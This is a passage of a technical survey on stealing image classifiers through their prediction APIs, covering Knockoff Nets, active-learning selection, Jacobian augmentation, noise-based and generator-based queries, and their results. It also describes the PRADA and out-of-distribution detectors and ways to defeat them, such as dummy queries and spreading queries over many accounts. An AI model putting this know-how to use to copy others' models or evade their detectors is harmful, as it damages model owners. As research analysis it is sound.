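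On all three tasks, the copies achieved at least 93.7% of the victim's performance. For example, if the victim was right 80% of the time, a copy at 93.7% would be right about 75% of the time. When the thief also had a small set of unlabelled pictures from the task itself, the copies achieved at least 98.6% of the victim's performance. A copy of Microsoft's commercial Azure Emotion API achieved 97.3% of the API's performance.

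### Knockoff Nets and random selection

Image services charged about $1 to $2 per thousand queries at the time, so 3.4 million queries would have cost between $3,400 and $6,800 and left a long record in the owner's logs. Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2018) asked in *Knockoff Nets* how good a copy the thief could make with far fewer queries. Their main results use 60,000.

Their thief does not know the victim's architecture, the data used to train and test it, or what the classes mean. The seventeenth number in the probability vector could stand for a sparrow or a disease. But the service returns the full vector, so in that respect this thief has more information than the one in Copycat CNN.

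The thief picks a large public collection of pictures, sends some of them to the prediction API and records the answers. The thief then trains a network pretrained on ImageNet to reproduce those answers, using the cross-entropy loss from the previous section. The simplest way to choose the pictures is at random, without repeats. This wastes queries if most of the collection has little to do with the task, for example if the thief sends many pictures of dogs to a bird classifier.

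Orekondy and colleagues attacked four ResNet-34 networks, all pretrained on ImageNet. One sorted pictures into 256 kinds of object, one into 200 bird species and one into 67 kinds of indoor scene. The fourth graded diabetic eye disease on a five-point scale from scans of the retina. The thief took query images from ImageNet's 1.2 million pictures or from 550,000 in OpenImages, a collection of Flickr photos.

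With random ImageNet queries, the copies reached between 82% and 96% of their victims' accuracy. The bird copy classified 68.0% of test pictures correctly, against the victim's 76.5%, although only two of the 200 species have a matching class in ImageNet. Even if the copy got every picture of those two species right, it must have averaged nearly 68% on the other 198.

The copies often learned such classes from pictures that make no sense to a person as examples of them. The object classifier had a Homer Simpson class, and the victim model gave that label to ImageNet pictures that had nothing to do with him. The copy still recognised him in test pictures. In one that it got wrong, it scored Superman at 0.42 and Homer at 0.40.

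### The adaptive policy

To waste fewer queries, Orekondy and colleagues also built a policy that learns from the victim's answers which kinds of picture to send. The policy needs a label for every picture in the public collection and arranges these labels in a tree. The researchers grouped ImageNet's 1,000 labels into 30 clusters by visual similarity.

The policy starts at the top of the tree and picks one branch at each level until it reaches a label, then draws pictures with that label. Each branch $z$ has a number $H(z)$, called its potential, and softmax turns the potentials of neighbouring branches into probabilities:

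$$\pi(z) = \frac{e^{H(z)}}{\sum_{z'} e^{H(z')}}$$

After the victim answers, the policy calculates a reward $r$ and compares it with the average recent reward $\bar r$. It then updates the branch it chose, $z$, and each neighbouring branch $z'$ that it passed over:

$$H(z) \leftarrow H(z) + \alpha\,(r - \bar r)\,(1 - \pi(z)), \qquad H(z') \leftarrow H(z') - \alpha\,(r - \bar r)\,\pi(z')$$

The step size $\alpha$ is one divided by the number of times the policy has chosen $z$. This is a gradient bandit method. The paper's second formula has a plus sign where the standard method has a minus. With a plus, a good reward would also raise the scores of branches the policy did not choose.

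Suppose there are three branches (animals, vehicles and furniture), each with potential 0 and probability 1/3. The policy tries animals for the first time and gets a reward of 0.9, which is 0.4 above the recent average of 0.5. The potential of animals rises by 0.4 × 2/3 = 0.27, and the other two potentials each fall by 0.4 × 1/3 = 0.13. The policy now chooses animals with probability 0.43 and each of the others with probability 0.29.

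The reward can combine three measures. Write $p$ for the victim's probability vector and $\bar p$ for the average of its recent vectors.

- Certainty is the highest probability in $p$ minus the second highest. A confident answer suggests that the picture resembles the victim's training data. The vector (0.70, 0.25, 0.05) scores 0.45.
- Diversity is $\sum_k \max(0,\, p_k - \bar p_k)$, which is high when the victim favours a class that has been rare lately. If the recent average is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the same vector scores only 0.10, while (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) scores 0.70. Without this measure, the policy could keep sending pictures that all get the same confident label.
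- Loss is the cross-entropy between the victim's vector and the copy's. It directs queries to pictures on which the copy is still wrong.

The policy rescales the measures to run from 0 to 1 and adds them up. It sends four pictures at a time and trains the copy a little after each batch, because the loss reward depends on an up-to-date copy. When the budget runs out, the thief trains the copy again on the whole transfer set.

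### Where the policy beat random selection

The table gives the accuracy of copies made with 60,000 queries. The combined pool contains 2.2 million pictures from ImageNet, OpenImages and the training sets of all four victim models.

| | Objects | Birds | Indoor scenes | Eye disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim model | 78.8% | 76.5% | 74.9% | 58.1% |
| ImageNet, random | 75.4% | 68.0% | 66.5% | 47.7% |
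| ImageNet, adaptive | 76.2% | 69.7% | 69.9% | 44.6% |
| OpenImages, random | 73.6% | 65.6% | 69.9% | 47.0% |
| OpenImages, adaptive | 74.2% | 70.1% | 70.2% | 47.7% |
| Combined pool, random | 76.6% | 68.3% | 68.3% | 48.9% |
| Combined pool, adaptive | 82.7% | 74.7% | 76.3% | 48.3% |

The policy improved accuracy in ten of the twelve comparisons, though Orekondy and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent. On eye disease, accuracy was 3.1 points lower with ImageNet and 0.6 lower with the combined pool. They explain that the eye disease victim gave confident answers to all pictures, so the certainty reward did not separate useful queries from useless ones.

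The gains were largest with the combined pool, at 6 to 8 points on the other three tasks. On the bird task, the policy reached 68.3% with 10,000 queries, matching what random selection reached with 60,000. But this pool contains the victim's own training pictures, which the policy learned to find. On the bird task, it sent those first and, when they ran out, sent related pictures such as ostriches. A real thief rarely has the victim's training set mixed into a public collection.

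In the realistic case, where the thief uses ImageNet or OpenImages alone, most gains were between 0.3 and 1.7 points. The two larger gains were 3.4 points for indoor scenes with ImageNet and 4.5 for birds with OpenImages. The policy also needs labelled pictures, which random selection does not. So for most thieves, having a large and varied collection matters more than choosing from it cleverly.

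The image classes the policy favours also reveal the victim's subject to a thief who doesn't know it. Against the bird classifier, the policy came to favour ImageNet's goldfinches, house finches and juncos, followed by some less obvious choices such as vine snakes and jaguars.

### A copy of a commercial service for $30

Orekondy and colleagues also copied a commercial service that reports characteristics of faces. They spent $30 on queries, and the copies reached 76% to 82% of the service's performance.

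This attack required more knowledge than the ones on the four test victims. The team knew what the outputs meant, and they knew that the service returns a probability vector for each face it finds, so a picture without a face wastes a query. They therefore drew their queries from 220,000 pictures of celebrities and 98,000 faces cut out of OpenImages. They chose the pictures at random because these collections had no suitable labels to guide the policy.

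The copy trained on the more varied OpenImages faces was better, scoring 82% on test pictures from both collections. A copy with 101 layers did about as well as one with 34. The team had no access to the service's own test data, so they took the service's answers for about 5,000 pictures and screened them by hand. This means the result partly measures agreement with the service rather than accuracy. The $30 does not include the cost of training the copy.

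### Choosing pictures with the copy's own predictions

The Knockoff policy chooses kinds of picture and learns only from queries the thief has already paid for. ActiveThief, an attack from 2020, chooses individual pictures by running the unfinished copy on them, which uses no queries. It adapts pool-based active learning, which reduces labelling work by having people label only the most informative examples in a large pool, but it uses the victim model as the labeller.

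1. Send a small random set of public pictures to the victim and train a first copy on the answers.
2. Run this copy on all the pictures that remain in the pool.
3. Use its predictions to choose the next batch, and send that batch to the victim.
4. Train the copy on all the answers so far, and repeat from step 2 until the budget is gone.

Suppose the thief has sent one picture, of a tiger, and the victim has returned (0.80, 0.10, 0.10) for cat, dog and fox. The thief can send two of the five remaining pictures. The table gives the copy's predictions for all five. Entropy, $-\sum_i q_i \ln q_i$, measures how evenly a prediction spreads over the classes. The last column is the straight-line distance between the copy's vector and the tiger's.

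| Picture | Copy's prediction | Entropy | Distance from the tiger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lynx | (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) | 0.39 | 0.12 |
| Rug | (0.40, 0.35, 0.25) | 1.08 | 0.49 |
| Blanket | (0.42, 0.38, 0.20) | 1.05 | 0.48 |
| Wolf | (0.10, 0.80, 0.10) | 0.64 | 0.99 |
| Brick wall | (0.05, 0.15, 0.80) | 0.61 | 1.03 |

Uncertainty selection chooses the pictures with the highest entropy, the rug and the blanket. Both lie close to the copy's decision boundaries, where the victim's answer is most likely to correct the copy. But the copy's predictions for the two pictures are nearly the same, so the second answer will probably add little to the first.

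When selecting by diversity, the thief first sends the picture farthest from those already sent, which is the brick wall. The thief then measures each remaining picture's distance to the tiger or the brick wall, whichever is nearer. The wolf is farthest, at 0.96, so the thief sends it next. These two queries cover different classes, but neither is near a boundary according to the copy's predictions.

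A thief can combine the two by shortlisting uncertain pictures and choosing varied ones from the shortlist. If the shortlist held the three pictures with the highest entropy, the thief would send the wolf and then the rug, and skip the blanket. *A framework for the extraction of Deep Neural Networks* (2019), an earlier paper on the same attack, introduced such combinations.

*Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (2022) describes another measure of closeness to a boundary, from ActiveThief. It uses an algorithm called DeepFool to find the smallest change to a picture that makes the copy switch labels, and the thief sends the pictures that need the least change. This measures distance in the picture itself, whereas entropy uses only the output probabilities.

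*A framework for the extraction of Deep Neural Networks* reports that its attack, using 30,000 queries, achieved 4.7 times the fidelity of an attack that sent random noise, averaged over image tasks. For text classifiers the factor was 2.1. Fidelity cannot exceed 100%, so the noise attack must have done very poorly on images to allow a factor of 4.7. The thief both replaced noise with real data and chose which of that data to send, so the comparison gives little evidence of how much the choosing contributed.

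*ALDEN* (2026) builds on this idea, using active learning to extract private data from systems that look up documents before they answer. It credits ActiveThief with copying image and text classifiers on 10% to 30% of the query budget, presumably compared with sending the whole public collection. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (2023) is more sceptical, noting that research on active learning itself reports smaller savings than the extraction literature, and that most of the improvement depends on the data the learner had at the start.

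The Knockoff experiments also seem to contradict ActiveThief on one point, though the two attacks probably measure different things. When Orekondy and colleagues rewarded uncertainty instead of certainty, the results were worse because the policy sent irrelevant pictures. The Knockoff reward for certainty is based on the victim's answers, and a victim's probabilities are often spread out when a picture has nothing to do with its task. ActiveThief measures the spread in the copy's predictions, which also shows where the copy could still improve. Even so, a half-trained copy can give spread-out predictions for many useless pictures.

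### The Knockoff copies of Chen and colleagues

The victims and copies so far were pretrained networks. Chen and colleagues tested the Knockoff attack on three of the smaller victims from their test bed, using copies that had the victim's architecture but started from random parameters. The table compares these copies with those the team made by pruning 60% of the victim's weights and finetuning the rest.

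| Victim's task | Public data for the queries | Victim | Knockoff copy | 60% pruned copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Clothing pictures (Fashion-MNIST) | 98.5% | 94.8 ± 0.6% | 98.6 ± 0.1% |
| Photographs, 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | Photographs, 100 other classes (CIFAR-100) | 84.8% | 74.4 ± 1.0% | 81.1 ± 0.6% |
| Spoken words (SpeechCommands) | An independent speech dataset | 94.9% | 86.6 ± 0.5% | 95.0 ± 0.5% |

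The digit copy learned to recognize digits by training on pictures of shirts and shoes. It makes about three and a half times as many mistakes as the victim, with an accuracy of 94.8% compared with 98.5%. The photograph copy lost 10.4 percentage points of accuracy and the speech copy lost 8.3. A thief who has the parameters can therefore make a clearly better copy than one who sends public data, at least for small networks like these. All three Knockoff copies were still similar enough to their victims for DeepJudge to identify them.

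### Which assumptions the attack needs

Atli and colleagues tested whether Knockoff Nets threatens real services. They first repeated the attack with 100,000 random ImageNet pictures, on three of the original tasks and two new ones, traffic signs and CIFAR-10. They then changed its assumptions one at a time. The last two columns come from a test of what happens when the service returns only a label.

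| Victim's task | Classes | Victim | Copy in the repeat | Copy from full vectors | Copy from labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 256 | 74.6% | 72.2% | 68.5% | 41.9% |
| Birds | 200 | 77.2% | 70.9% | 54.8% | 18.0% |
| Eye disease | 5 | 71.1% | 53.5% | 59.3% | 54.7% |
| Traffic signs | 43 | 98.1% | 94.8% | 92.4% | 91.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 94.6% | 88.2% | 71.1% | 53.6% |

The repeat largely confirmed the original results, except that the eye-disease copy recovered 75% of its victim's accuracy rather than 82%. The CIFAR-10 copy's 88.2% is close to the 87.1% that Mei and colleagues later got from an undefended service.

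The full-vector copies in the label test have different accuracies from those in the repeat, and the paper doesn't explain why, so only the difference between the last two columns is informative. Without the probabilities, the object copy was 27 points less accurate and the bird copy 37. Atli and colleagues attribute these losses to the number of classes, since a single label leaves out more when there are 200 alternatives. Their own figures don't all fit this explanation, because the CIFAR-10 copy lost 17.5 points with ten classes, while the traffic-sign copy lost less than one with 43.

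Orekondy and colleagues had found a smaller loss of accuracy. Their copies of an object-recognition model kept 76% to 84% of their accuracy when trained on labels alone, compared with 61% in the later test. They kept 91% when trained on the top two probabilities and 96% with the top five. Many commercial services return a similarly short list. Google Cloud Vision returned up to 20 of more than 10,000 labels, and Atli and colleagues expect such limits to weaken the attack. The top-five result suggests that the effect could be small, although neither group tested a victim model with 10,000 classes.

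Changing the victim weakened the attack more. Atli and colleagues replaced the pretrained victims for traffic signs and CIFAR-10 with small networks of five and nine layers, trained from scratch. These victims had accuracies of 91.5% and 84.5%, but ResNet-34 copies of them reached only 54.5% and 61.4%. Copies that used another pretrained architecture, VGG-16, did slightly better, at 56.2% and 64.7%.

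A mismatch of architectures doesn't explain this by itself, because a VGG-16 copy of the pretrained ResNet-34 victim still reached 90.1% on traffic signs and 82.9% on CIFAR-10. In the successful pairs, both networks had been pretrained on ImageNet, so they probably computed similar features before the attack began. The small victims had learned their own features, and ImageNet pictures seem to have revealed less about them. But the small victims also differed from the large ones in size and training method, so the experiment can't isolate the cause.

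The choice of public data also affects how accurate the copy is. When the thief sent retina scans to the other four victims, the copies' accuracy was between 3.9% and 41.9%. Retina scans look similar to one another, so they vary little in the features that distinguish birds or traffic signs.

Even a varied collection can include few examples of some classes. The CIFAR-10 victim labeled few of the 100,000 ImageNet pictures "deer" or "horse". The copy was right on 84% of deer and 79% of horses, compared with the victim's 95% and 96%, but was only three points behind on cats. A thief could look for more pictures that get the rare labels, which the diversity reward in the Knockoff policy encourages.

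### Detecting queries that don't belong

Unrelated pictures are easy to collect, but they look different from the victim's training data. Atli and colleagues built a filter that checks whether each picture resembles that data before it reaches the service. Inputs that do not are called out-of-distribution.

The filter is a ResNet-101 pretrained on ImageNet, with its last layer replaced by a simple two-way classifier. The team trained only that layer, using the victim's training pictures as examples of honest queries and 90,000 ImageNet pictures as examples of a thief's queries. This training takes minutes on an ordinary processor. The team tested the filter on new pictures from ImageNet and on 20,000 from OpenImages, a dataset not used in training.

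| Victim's task | ImageNet queries caught | OpenImages queries caught | Honest queries let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 63% | 61% | 56–59% |
| Birds | 93% | 93% | 93% |
| Eye disease | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Traffic signs | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| CIFAR-10 | 96% | 96% | 96% |

The filter works well for specialised services and transfers from one public collection to another. It judges each query separately, so the thief gains nothing by spreading queries over many accounts. This is an advantage over Mei and colleagues' detector, which needs a series of queries from the same account.

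A filter with a 93% success rate can still block many honest queries. Suppose a thief sends one in every hundred of the bird service's queries. Out of 10,000 queries, the filter would catch 93 of the thief's 100 but also stop about 693 of the 9,900 honest ones, so nearly nine in ten of the queries it stopped would be honest. The honest queries in the test also came from the same dataset as the training pictures, while real customers send blurrier and stranger pictures.

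For the object classifier, the filter does little better than chance. About 42% of that victim's classes also appear in ImageNet, so the thief's pictures resemble the customers'. Two of three older detection methods caught more of the thief's queries, between 83% and 88%, but only at settings that stopped as many honest queries as the filter did, more than 40%. When set to let through 95% of honest queries, the three methods caught between 5% and 13% of the thief's. This kind of detection is therefore unsuitable for general-purpose services, which accept pictures of almost anything.

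The tests also used randomly chosen queries. The adaptive Knockoff policy would probably be harder to catch, because it learns to send bird pictures to a bird classifier. A thief who knows what the service is for can defeat any detector of this type by collecting unlabelled pictures of the right kind from search engines or data vendors. Atli and colleagues consider making customers pay in advance for more than 100,000 queries. This would make it expensive to set up many fake accounts, but it would also shut out honest customers who can't afford it.

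When a thief already has so much suitable data, less of the copy's performance may come from the victim. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* argues that the success reported for extraction attacks comes mostly from the data the thief already had, and that the literature therefore greatly overestimates the attacks. The objection is fair when the thief's pictures resemble the victim's training set, and pretraining on ImageNet gives even the Knockoff thief a large head start. But ImageNet doesn't label 198 of the victim's bird species, so the Knockoff copy could only have learned those from the victim's answers.

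## Synthesising the queries adaptively

A thief without a suitable collection of pictures can compute the queries instead. The service will return an answer for any list of pixel values, but almost all of these lists look like static, and there are far too many to try. For example, there are $256^{784}$ possible grey pictures of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 brightness levels. The thief can use the unfinished copy to help choose among them, because the thief has all its parameters and can calculate how its answers change with each pixel.

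### Jacobian-based augmentation

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, used this idea to grow a large set of queries from about a hundred real examples. Let the copy $F$ turn an input of $n$ numbers into $K$ class probabilities. Its Jacobian at the input $x$ is the table of derivatives

$$J_F(x) = \left[\frac{\partial F_j}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

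with one row $j$ for each class and one column $i$ for each pixel. For the ten digits of MNIST, it has 10 rows and 784 columns. Each entry gives how fast the probability of one class rises as one pixel gets brighter. The thief takes the row for the label $O(x)$ that the victim gave the input, keeps only the signs, and moves every pixel by a fixed step $\lambda$:

$$x' = x + \lambda \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(J_F(x)[O(x)]\big)$$

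Suppose a picture has only two pixels, with brightness (0.40, 0.70), and the victim labels it "cat". If the copy's cat probability rises with the first pixel and falls with the second, the signs are (+, −). With $\lambda = 0.1$, the new picture is (0.50, 0.60).

The full attack repeats this step:

1. Collect a few real inputs, called seeds, and send them to the victim for labels.
2. Train a copy from scratch on all the labelled inputs.
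3. Apply the rule once to every input in the set.
4. Send the new inputs to the victim, add them to the set with their labels, and return to step 2.

Each round doubles the set, so 150 seeds become 9,600 inputs after six rounds. Papernot and colleagues reason that the copy needs more examples in the directions where its output changes fastest. They had also tried querying with random noise, but the copies did not learn from it.

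The rule as Papernot and colleagues wrote it moves each input towards a higher probability for its own label, which is usually away from the decision boundary. Two later papers, *PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) and *MAZE* (Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi, 2020), describe the same attack with the opposite sign. They use the gradient of the loss for the label, which moves the input towards the boundary. Results for "Jacobian-based augmentation" in different papers may therefore come from slightly different attacks. Papernot and colleagues also found that reversing the step every few rounds raised a copy's agreement with one victim from 78.0% to 89.3%. They suggest that steps in a constant direction eventually push pixels outside their valid range.

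### Copies made to fool the original

Papernot and colleagues wanted adversarial examples that transfer, meaning altered inputs that fool the copy and then the victim model. They say explicitly that they did not design the augmentation to maximise the copy's accuracy. Their thief sees only labels, which is less information than most later attacks assume.

Their main target was a digit classifier with 95.0% accuracy, which MetaMind, an online service, had trained for them on 50,000 MNIST digits. MetaMind did not reveal the architecture or the training method. The team made one copy from 150 MNIST test digits and another from 100 digits they had drawn on a laptop's trackpad. After six rounds, the copies were 81.2% and 67.0% accurate, respectively.

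Both copies were good enough for the attack. The team altered test digits to fool each copy, changing pixels by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. MetaMind's classifier misread 84.2% of the pictures made with the first copy and 78.7% of those made with the second. The second copy was 14 points less accurate, but its pictures fooled the classifier only 5.5 points less often. In a similar test on traffic signs, a copy with 60.1% accuracy did as well as or better than two copies with 71.4%.

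Classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google were even easier to fool. The team sent 800 queries to each classifier and trained a copy by logistic regression, which amounts to a single-layer network. Amazon's misclassified 96.2% of the altered digits, and Google's 88.9%.

Doubling soon becomes expensive, so the team also tested a version that extends only a random sample of the inputs after the first few rounds. If $n$ seeds double for $\sigma$ rounds and the thief then adds $\kappa$ inputs per round until round $\rho$, the total is

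$$n \cdot 2^{\sigma} + \kappa\,(\rho - \sigma)$$

Ten rounds take 3,600 queries instead of 102,400 if the attack starts with 100 seeds, doubles the set in each of the first three rounds, and adds 400 inputs in each later round. In the test against Amazon, this version with the reversing step used 2,000 queries and fooled the classifier 95.7% of the time, compared with 96.8% for the original attack with 6,400 queries.

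### Better steps and better training

Juuti and colleagues wanted copies that were accurate as well as useful for fooling the victim. They found that repeated steps can produce nearly identical synthetic inputs when the copy barely changes between rounds, so the victim's answers add little information.

They tried two remedies. The first moves each new input towards a different, randomly chosen class in several small steps, computing a fresh gradient for each step. The second randomly shifts a picture's brightness or colour channels, without using the copy. They also chose the copy's learning rate and training time by cross-validation, which means training on part of the seeds and testing on the rest.

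The table gives the copies' agreement with the victim on test pictures, a form of fidelity that weights every class equally. The thief had ten real seeds per class and received only labels.

| | Digits, seeds only | Digits, 102,400 queries | Traffic signs, seeds only | Traffic signs, 110,880 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papernot and colleagues' attack | 40.0% | 95.1% | 4.8% | 16.9% |
| Steps towards random classes | 82.9% | 97.9% | 32.0% | 47.6% |
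| Random colour shifts | 82.9% | 88.9% | 32.0% | 62.5% |

Better training settings alone raised agreement on the digits from 40.0% to 82.9% with the same 100 seeds. Random brightness shifts did 9 points worse than steps towards random classes on the digits, but random colour shifts did 15 points better than those steps on the traffic signs. Juuti and colleagues suggest that the shifts imitate differences in contrast between photographs. On the signs, a simple guess about how real pictures vary therefore improved fidelity more than using the copy's derivatives did. But the copy made with colour shifts was less useful for fooling the victim. Attempts to make the victim output a particular wrong sign succeeded 27.5% of the time with that copy, compared with 84.8% for the copy made with random-class steps.

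Real inputs were much more useful than synthetic ones. With 500 real digits (50 per class) and no synthetic queries, agreement reached 93%. With 50 real pictures of each of the 43 traffic signs, it reached 47%, about the same as with 430 real pictures and 110,000 synthetic ones from the random-class steps.

### Detecting the steps

Synthetic queries of this type leave a pattern in the owner's logs that an honest customer's pictures do not. If an attack moves each of 784 pixels by 0.1, each new picture lies at a straight-line distance of $0.1 \times \sqrt{784} = 2.8$ from the picture it came from, unless some pixels reach their minimum or maximum value.

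Juuti and colleagues' detector, PRADA, looks for this pattern in each customer's queries. When a query arrives, the detector finds the closest earlier query with the same predicted class and records the distance. To save memory, it compares new queries with only a subset of the old ones. Once it has more than 100 distances, it discards extreme values and applies the Shapiro–Wilk test, which measures how well the distances fit a bell curve. The test gives a number $W$ between 0 and 1, and the detector raises an alarm when $W$ falls below a threshold.

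On the digit classifier, with a threshold of 0.96, the detector caught Papernot and colleagues' attack after 120 queries and the random-class steps after 130. Each attack began with 100 real seeds, so the detector needed only 20 to 30 synthetic queries to catch it. It raised no false alarms for simulated honest customers.

Attacks were harder to detect on the traffic signs. A threshold of 0.87 raised no false alarms, but the detector missed the random-class steps, because their larger step size happened to produce distances like those between real signs. A threshold of 0.94 caught this attack after 440 queries but raised many false alarms for a customer whose car photographs the same sign repeatedly as it approaches, because those pictures are unusually close together.

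A thief can also send dummy queries to restore the bell curve. To hide 1,600 useful queries from Papernot and colleagues' attack on the digits, the thief would need at least 14,274 dummies. Across the attacks, dummies multiplied the number of queries by between 4 and 11. These figures are minimums because Juuti and colleagues only calculated the distances the thief would need, and failed when they tried to make suitable pictures. The detector examines each customer separately, so a simpler way to defeat it is to spread the queries over enough accounts.

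### Queries made of noise

All these attacks begin with real examples, but Roberts, Prabhu and McAteer (2019) used none in *Model Weight Theft With Just Noise Inputs*. They sent small classifiers 600,000 pictures of random black and white pixels. The average share of white pixels ranged from 1% in some pictures to 91% in others.

| | Victim | Copy trained on noise |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 99.0% | 95.9% |
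| Japanese characters (KMNIST) | 94.8% | 81.2% |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 92.2% | 75.3% |
| Printed letters (notMNIST) | 88.6% | 10.5% |

Papernot and colleagues' copies learned nothing from noise, whereas Roberts and colleagues succeeded on digits. Differences in what the thief had may explain this, since Roberts and colleagues provided full probability vectors and the victim's architecture, and sent many more queries. The vectors probably mattered a lot, because the victim labelled only 198 of the 600,000 pictures as a six. Labels alone would therefore have revealed little about sixes, while every vector includes a probability for six.

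Noise also works better when it has some of the structure of a picture. In a shorter test with 60,000 queries, copies trained on independent black and white pixels reached 76.6% on the digits, while copies trained on noise in which neighbouring pixels tend to match reached 98.0%.

Querying with random noise fails on harder tasks. In *Data-Free Model Extraction*, Truong, Walls and colleagues (2020) found that random inputs produced a copy of a house-number classifier (SVHN) that was 84.1% accurate, but a copy of a CIFAR-10 classifier that was only 10.0% accurate, no better than guessing. Kariyappa and colleagues also got 10.0% on CIFAR-10.

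### Adjusting the noise before sending it

The attack in *ES Attack* starts from noise too, but the thief uses the copy to shape each picture before sending it. One round has four steps:

1. Choose a random probability vector as a target, say (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) for cat, dog and fox.
2. Start with a picture of random noise and change its pixels until the copy's answer is close to the target.
3. Send the picture to the victim and record its answer.
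4. After making many such pictures, train the copy on the victim's answers and begin the next round.

The second step works like ordinary training, except that the copy's parameters stay fixed and the pixels change. Suppose the copy gives the noise the probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). The gradient for the raw scores is again probability minus target, or (0.3, −0.4, 0.1). The thief traces this gradient back through the copy to the pixels and adjusts them to lower the cat score and raise the dog score. The experiments used 30 adjustments per picture.

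If the victim then returns (0.1, 0.2, 0.7) for a picture that the copy classifies as a dog, the thief has found a large error in the copy. Because the targets are random vectors, the pictures include some that the copy classifies with confidence and some that it doesn't. Adjusting the pictures uses only the copy, so it requires no queries to the victim.

The table compares this attack with two simpler ones, all run for the same number of training passes. The victim models for the house numbers and CIFAR-10 are ResNet-18s.

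| | Digits | Japanese characters | House numbers | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | 99.1% | 95.7% | 95.4% | 91.1% |
| Copy from random noise | 72.2% | 56.4% | 50.7% | 11.7% |
| Copy from other public pictures | 99.0% | 59.4% | 74.8% | 48.7% |
| Copy from adjusted noise | 92.0% | 90.4% | 94.0% | 84.6% |

People cannot recognise anything in the adjusted pictures, yet the CIFAR-10 copy learned to classify real photographs from them. A second version of the attack trains a generator, a network that turns random numbers into pictures, to produce ones that the copy confidently assigns to a chosen class. This version did about as well as the first on the easier tasks but reached only 33.4% on CIFAR-10. The suspected cause is mode collapse, in which a generator keeps producing nearly the same few pictures.

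A thief can often find better public pictures than the ones used in this comparison, which makes the advantage of synthesised queries less impressive. Truong and colleagues copied a CIFAR-10 classifier that was 95.5% accurate by sending it 50,000 pictures from CIFAR-100, a related collection. Their copy was 93.5% accurate.

The attack also needs about 120 million queries for each of the easier tasks and 750 million for CIFAR-10. At Amazon's prices, these would cost $30,000 and $187,500. *ES Attack* says this is much cheaper than hiring experts and collecting data. That is doubtful for CIFAR-10, since the same money would pay $3.75 for each of the 50,000 training photographs. The argument is stronger for medical pictures, which a thief may be unable to obtain at any price.

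PRADA does not detect the attack. It took about 33 hours to process 300,000 queries against the digit classifier and raised no alarm. Juuti and colleagues had included images of random pixels in their examples of legitimate queries, so it isn't surprising that PRADA doesn't flag queries that begin as noise. A detector that compares queries with the training data, such as Mei and colleagues', has a better chance of detecting the attack.

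### Searching for disagreement

Adjusted noise shows the copy's errors only by luck, because the thief shapes each picture without knowing how the victim will answer. MAZE and Data-Free Model Extraction, two attacks from 2020, look for the errors directly. A generator $G$ turns a list of random numbers $z$ into a picture, and the thief trains it to make pictures on which the victim $V$ and the copy $C$ disagree. The thief trains the copy on the same pictures to remove the disagreement:

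$$\min_{C}\,\max_{G}\; \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\,D\big(V(G(z)),\,C(G(z))\big)\,\big]$$

$D$ measures how far apart the two answers are, and $\mathbb{E}_z$ is the average over random lists $z$. As the copy improves, the generator has to find new inputs on which the answers differ.

Training the copy is easy because the victim's answers are fixed targets. Training the generator requires the gradient of the disagreement between copy and victim with respect to the picture, and part of that gradient runs through the victim, whose parameters the thief doesn't have. Both attacks estimate this gradient from queries.

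Let $\ell(x)$ be the disagreement on the picture $x$, with gradient $g$. Choose a random direction $u$ of length 1 and move the picture a tiny distance $\epsilon$ along it. To a good approximation, the disagreement changes in proportion to the slope in that direction:

$$\frac{\ell(x + \epsilon u) - \ell(x)}{\epsilon} \approx g \cdot u$$

Multiplying this slope by $u$ gives a list of numbers as long as the picture. In $d$ dimensions, the square of each entry of a random $u$ averages $1/d$, and the product of two different entries averages zero. The average of $(g \cdot u)\,u$ is therefore $g/d$, so the thief multiplies by $d$ to get the gradient. Averaging over $m$ random directions gives the estimate

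$$\hat g = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} d\;\frac{\ell(x + \epsilon u_i) - \ell(x)}{\epsilon}\;u_i$$

Suppose a picture has two pixels and the true gradient is (3, 1). The direction (0.6, 0.8) has a slope of 2.6, which gives the estimate 2 × 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.12, 4.16). The direction (0.8, −0.6) has a slope of 1.8, which gives (2.88, −2.16). Each estimate is poor, but their average is exactly (3, 1) because the two directions are at right angles. Random directions usually leave some error.

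The thief then backpropagates the estimate through the generator. Estimating a gradient for the generator's parameters directly would be much harder, because the generator has millions of them, while a CIFAR-10 picture has only 3,072 numbers.

### How many queries the estimate takes

One estimate takes $m + 1$ queries, one for the picture itself and one for each shifted version. Training the copy takes one query per picture. If each round trains the generator $N_G$ times and the copy $N_C$ times on batches of $B$ pictures, the round takes

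$$B\,\big(N_G(m+1) + N_C\big)$$

queries. Kariyappa and colleagues used $B = 128$, $N_G = 1$, $N_C = 5$ and $m = 10$, which gives 128 × 16 = 2,048 queries per round. Their budget of 30 million pays for about 14,600 rounds. Eleven of every sixteen queries go into estimating gradients for the generator. To get more from the rest, they store the victim's answers and keep retraining the copy on them, which needs no further queries and raised accuracy by 7.3% on average.

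Truong and colleagues used a single random direction to estimate the gradient, which left five of every seven queries for training the copy. In 3,072 dimensions, such a direction is almost at right angles to the true gradient, but the sign of the slope along it still shows which way the disagreement increases. When the team reversed that sign at random half the time, the CIFAR-10 copy never exceeded 20% accuracy. With the correct sign, the copy reached 85% after 10 million queries using one direction, and after 20 million using ten.

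Truong and colleagues also changed the measure of disagreement. MAZE uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, whose gradient shrinks as the copy approaches the victim, so the generator gradually stops learning. Truong and colleagues add up the absolute differences between the two networks' raw scores. The service returns only probabilities, but the thief can take their logarithms and subtract the mean, which gives the raw scores shifted by their mean. For the photograph in the first section, the scores (2, 1, 0) become (1, 0, −1). In the trained networks they examined, the mean score was nearly zero, so the shift hardly mattered. The CIFAR-10 copy reached 88.1% accuracy with this measure, compared with 76.7% with the divergence.

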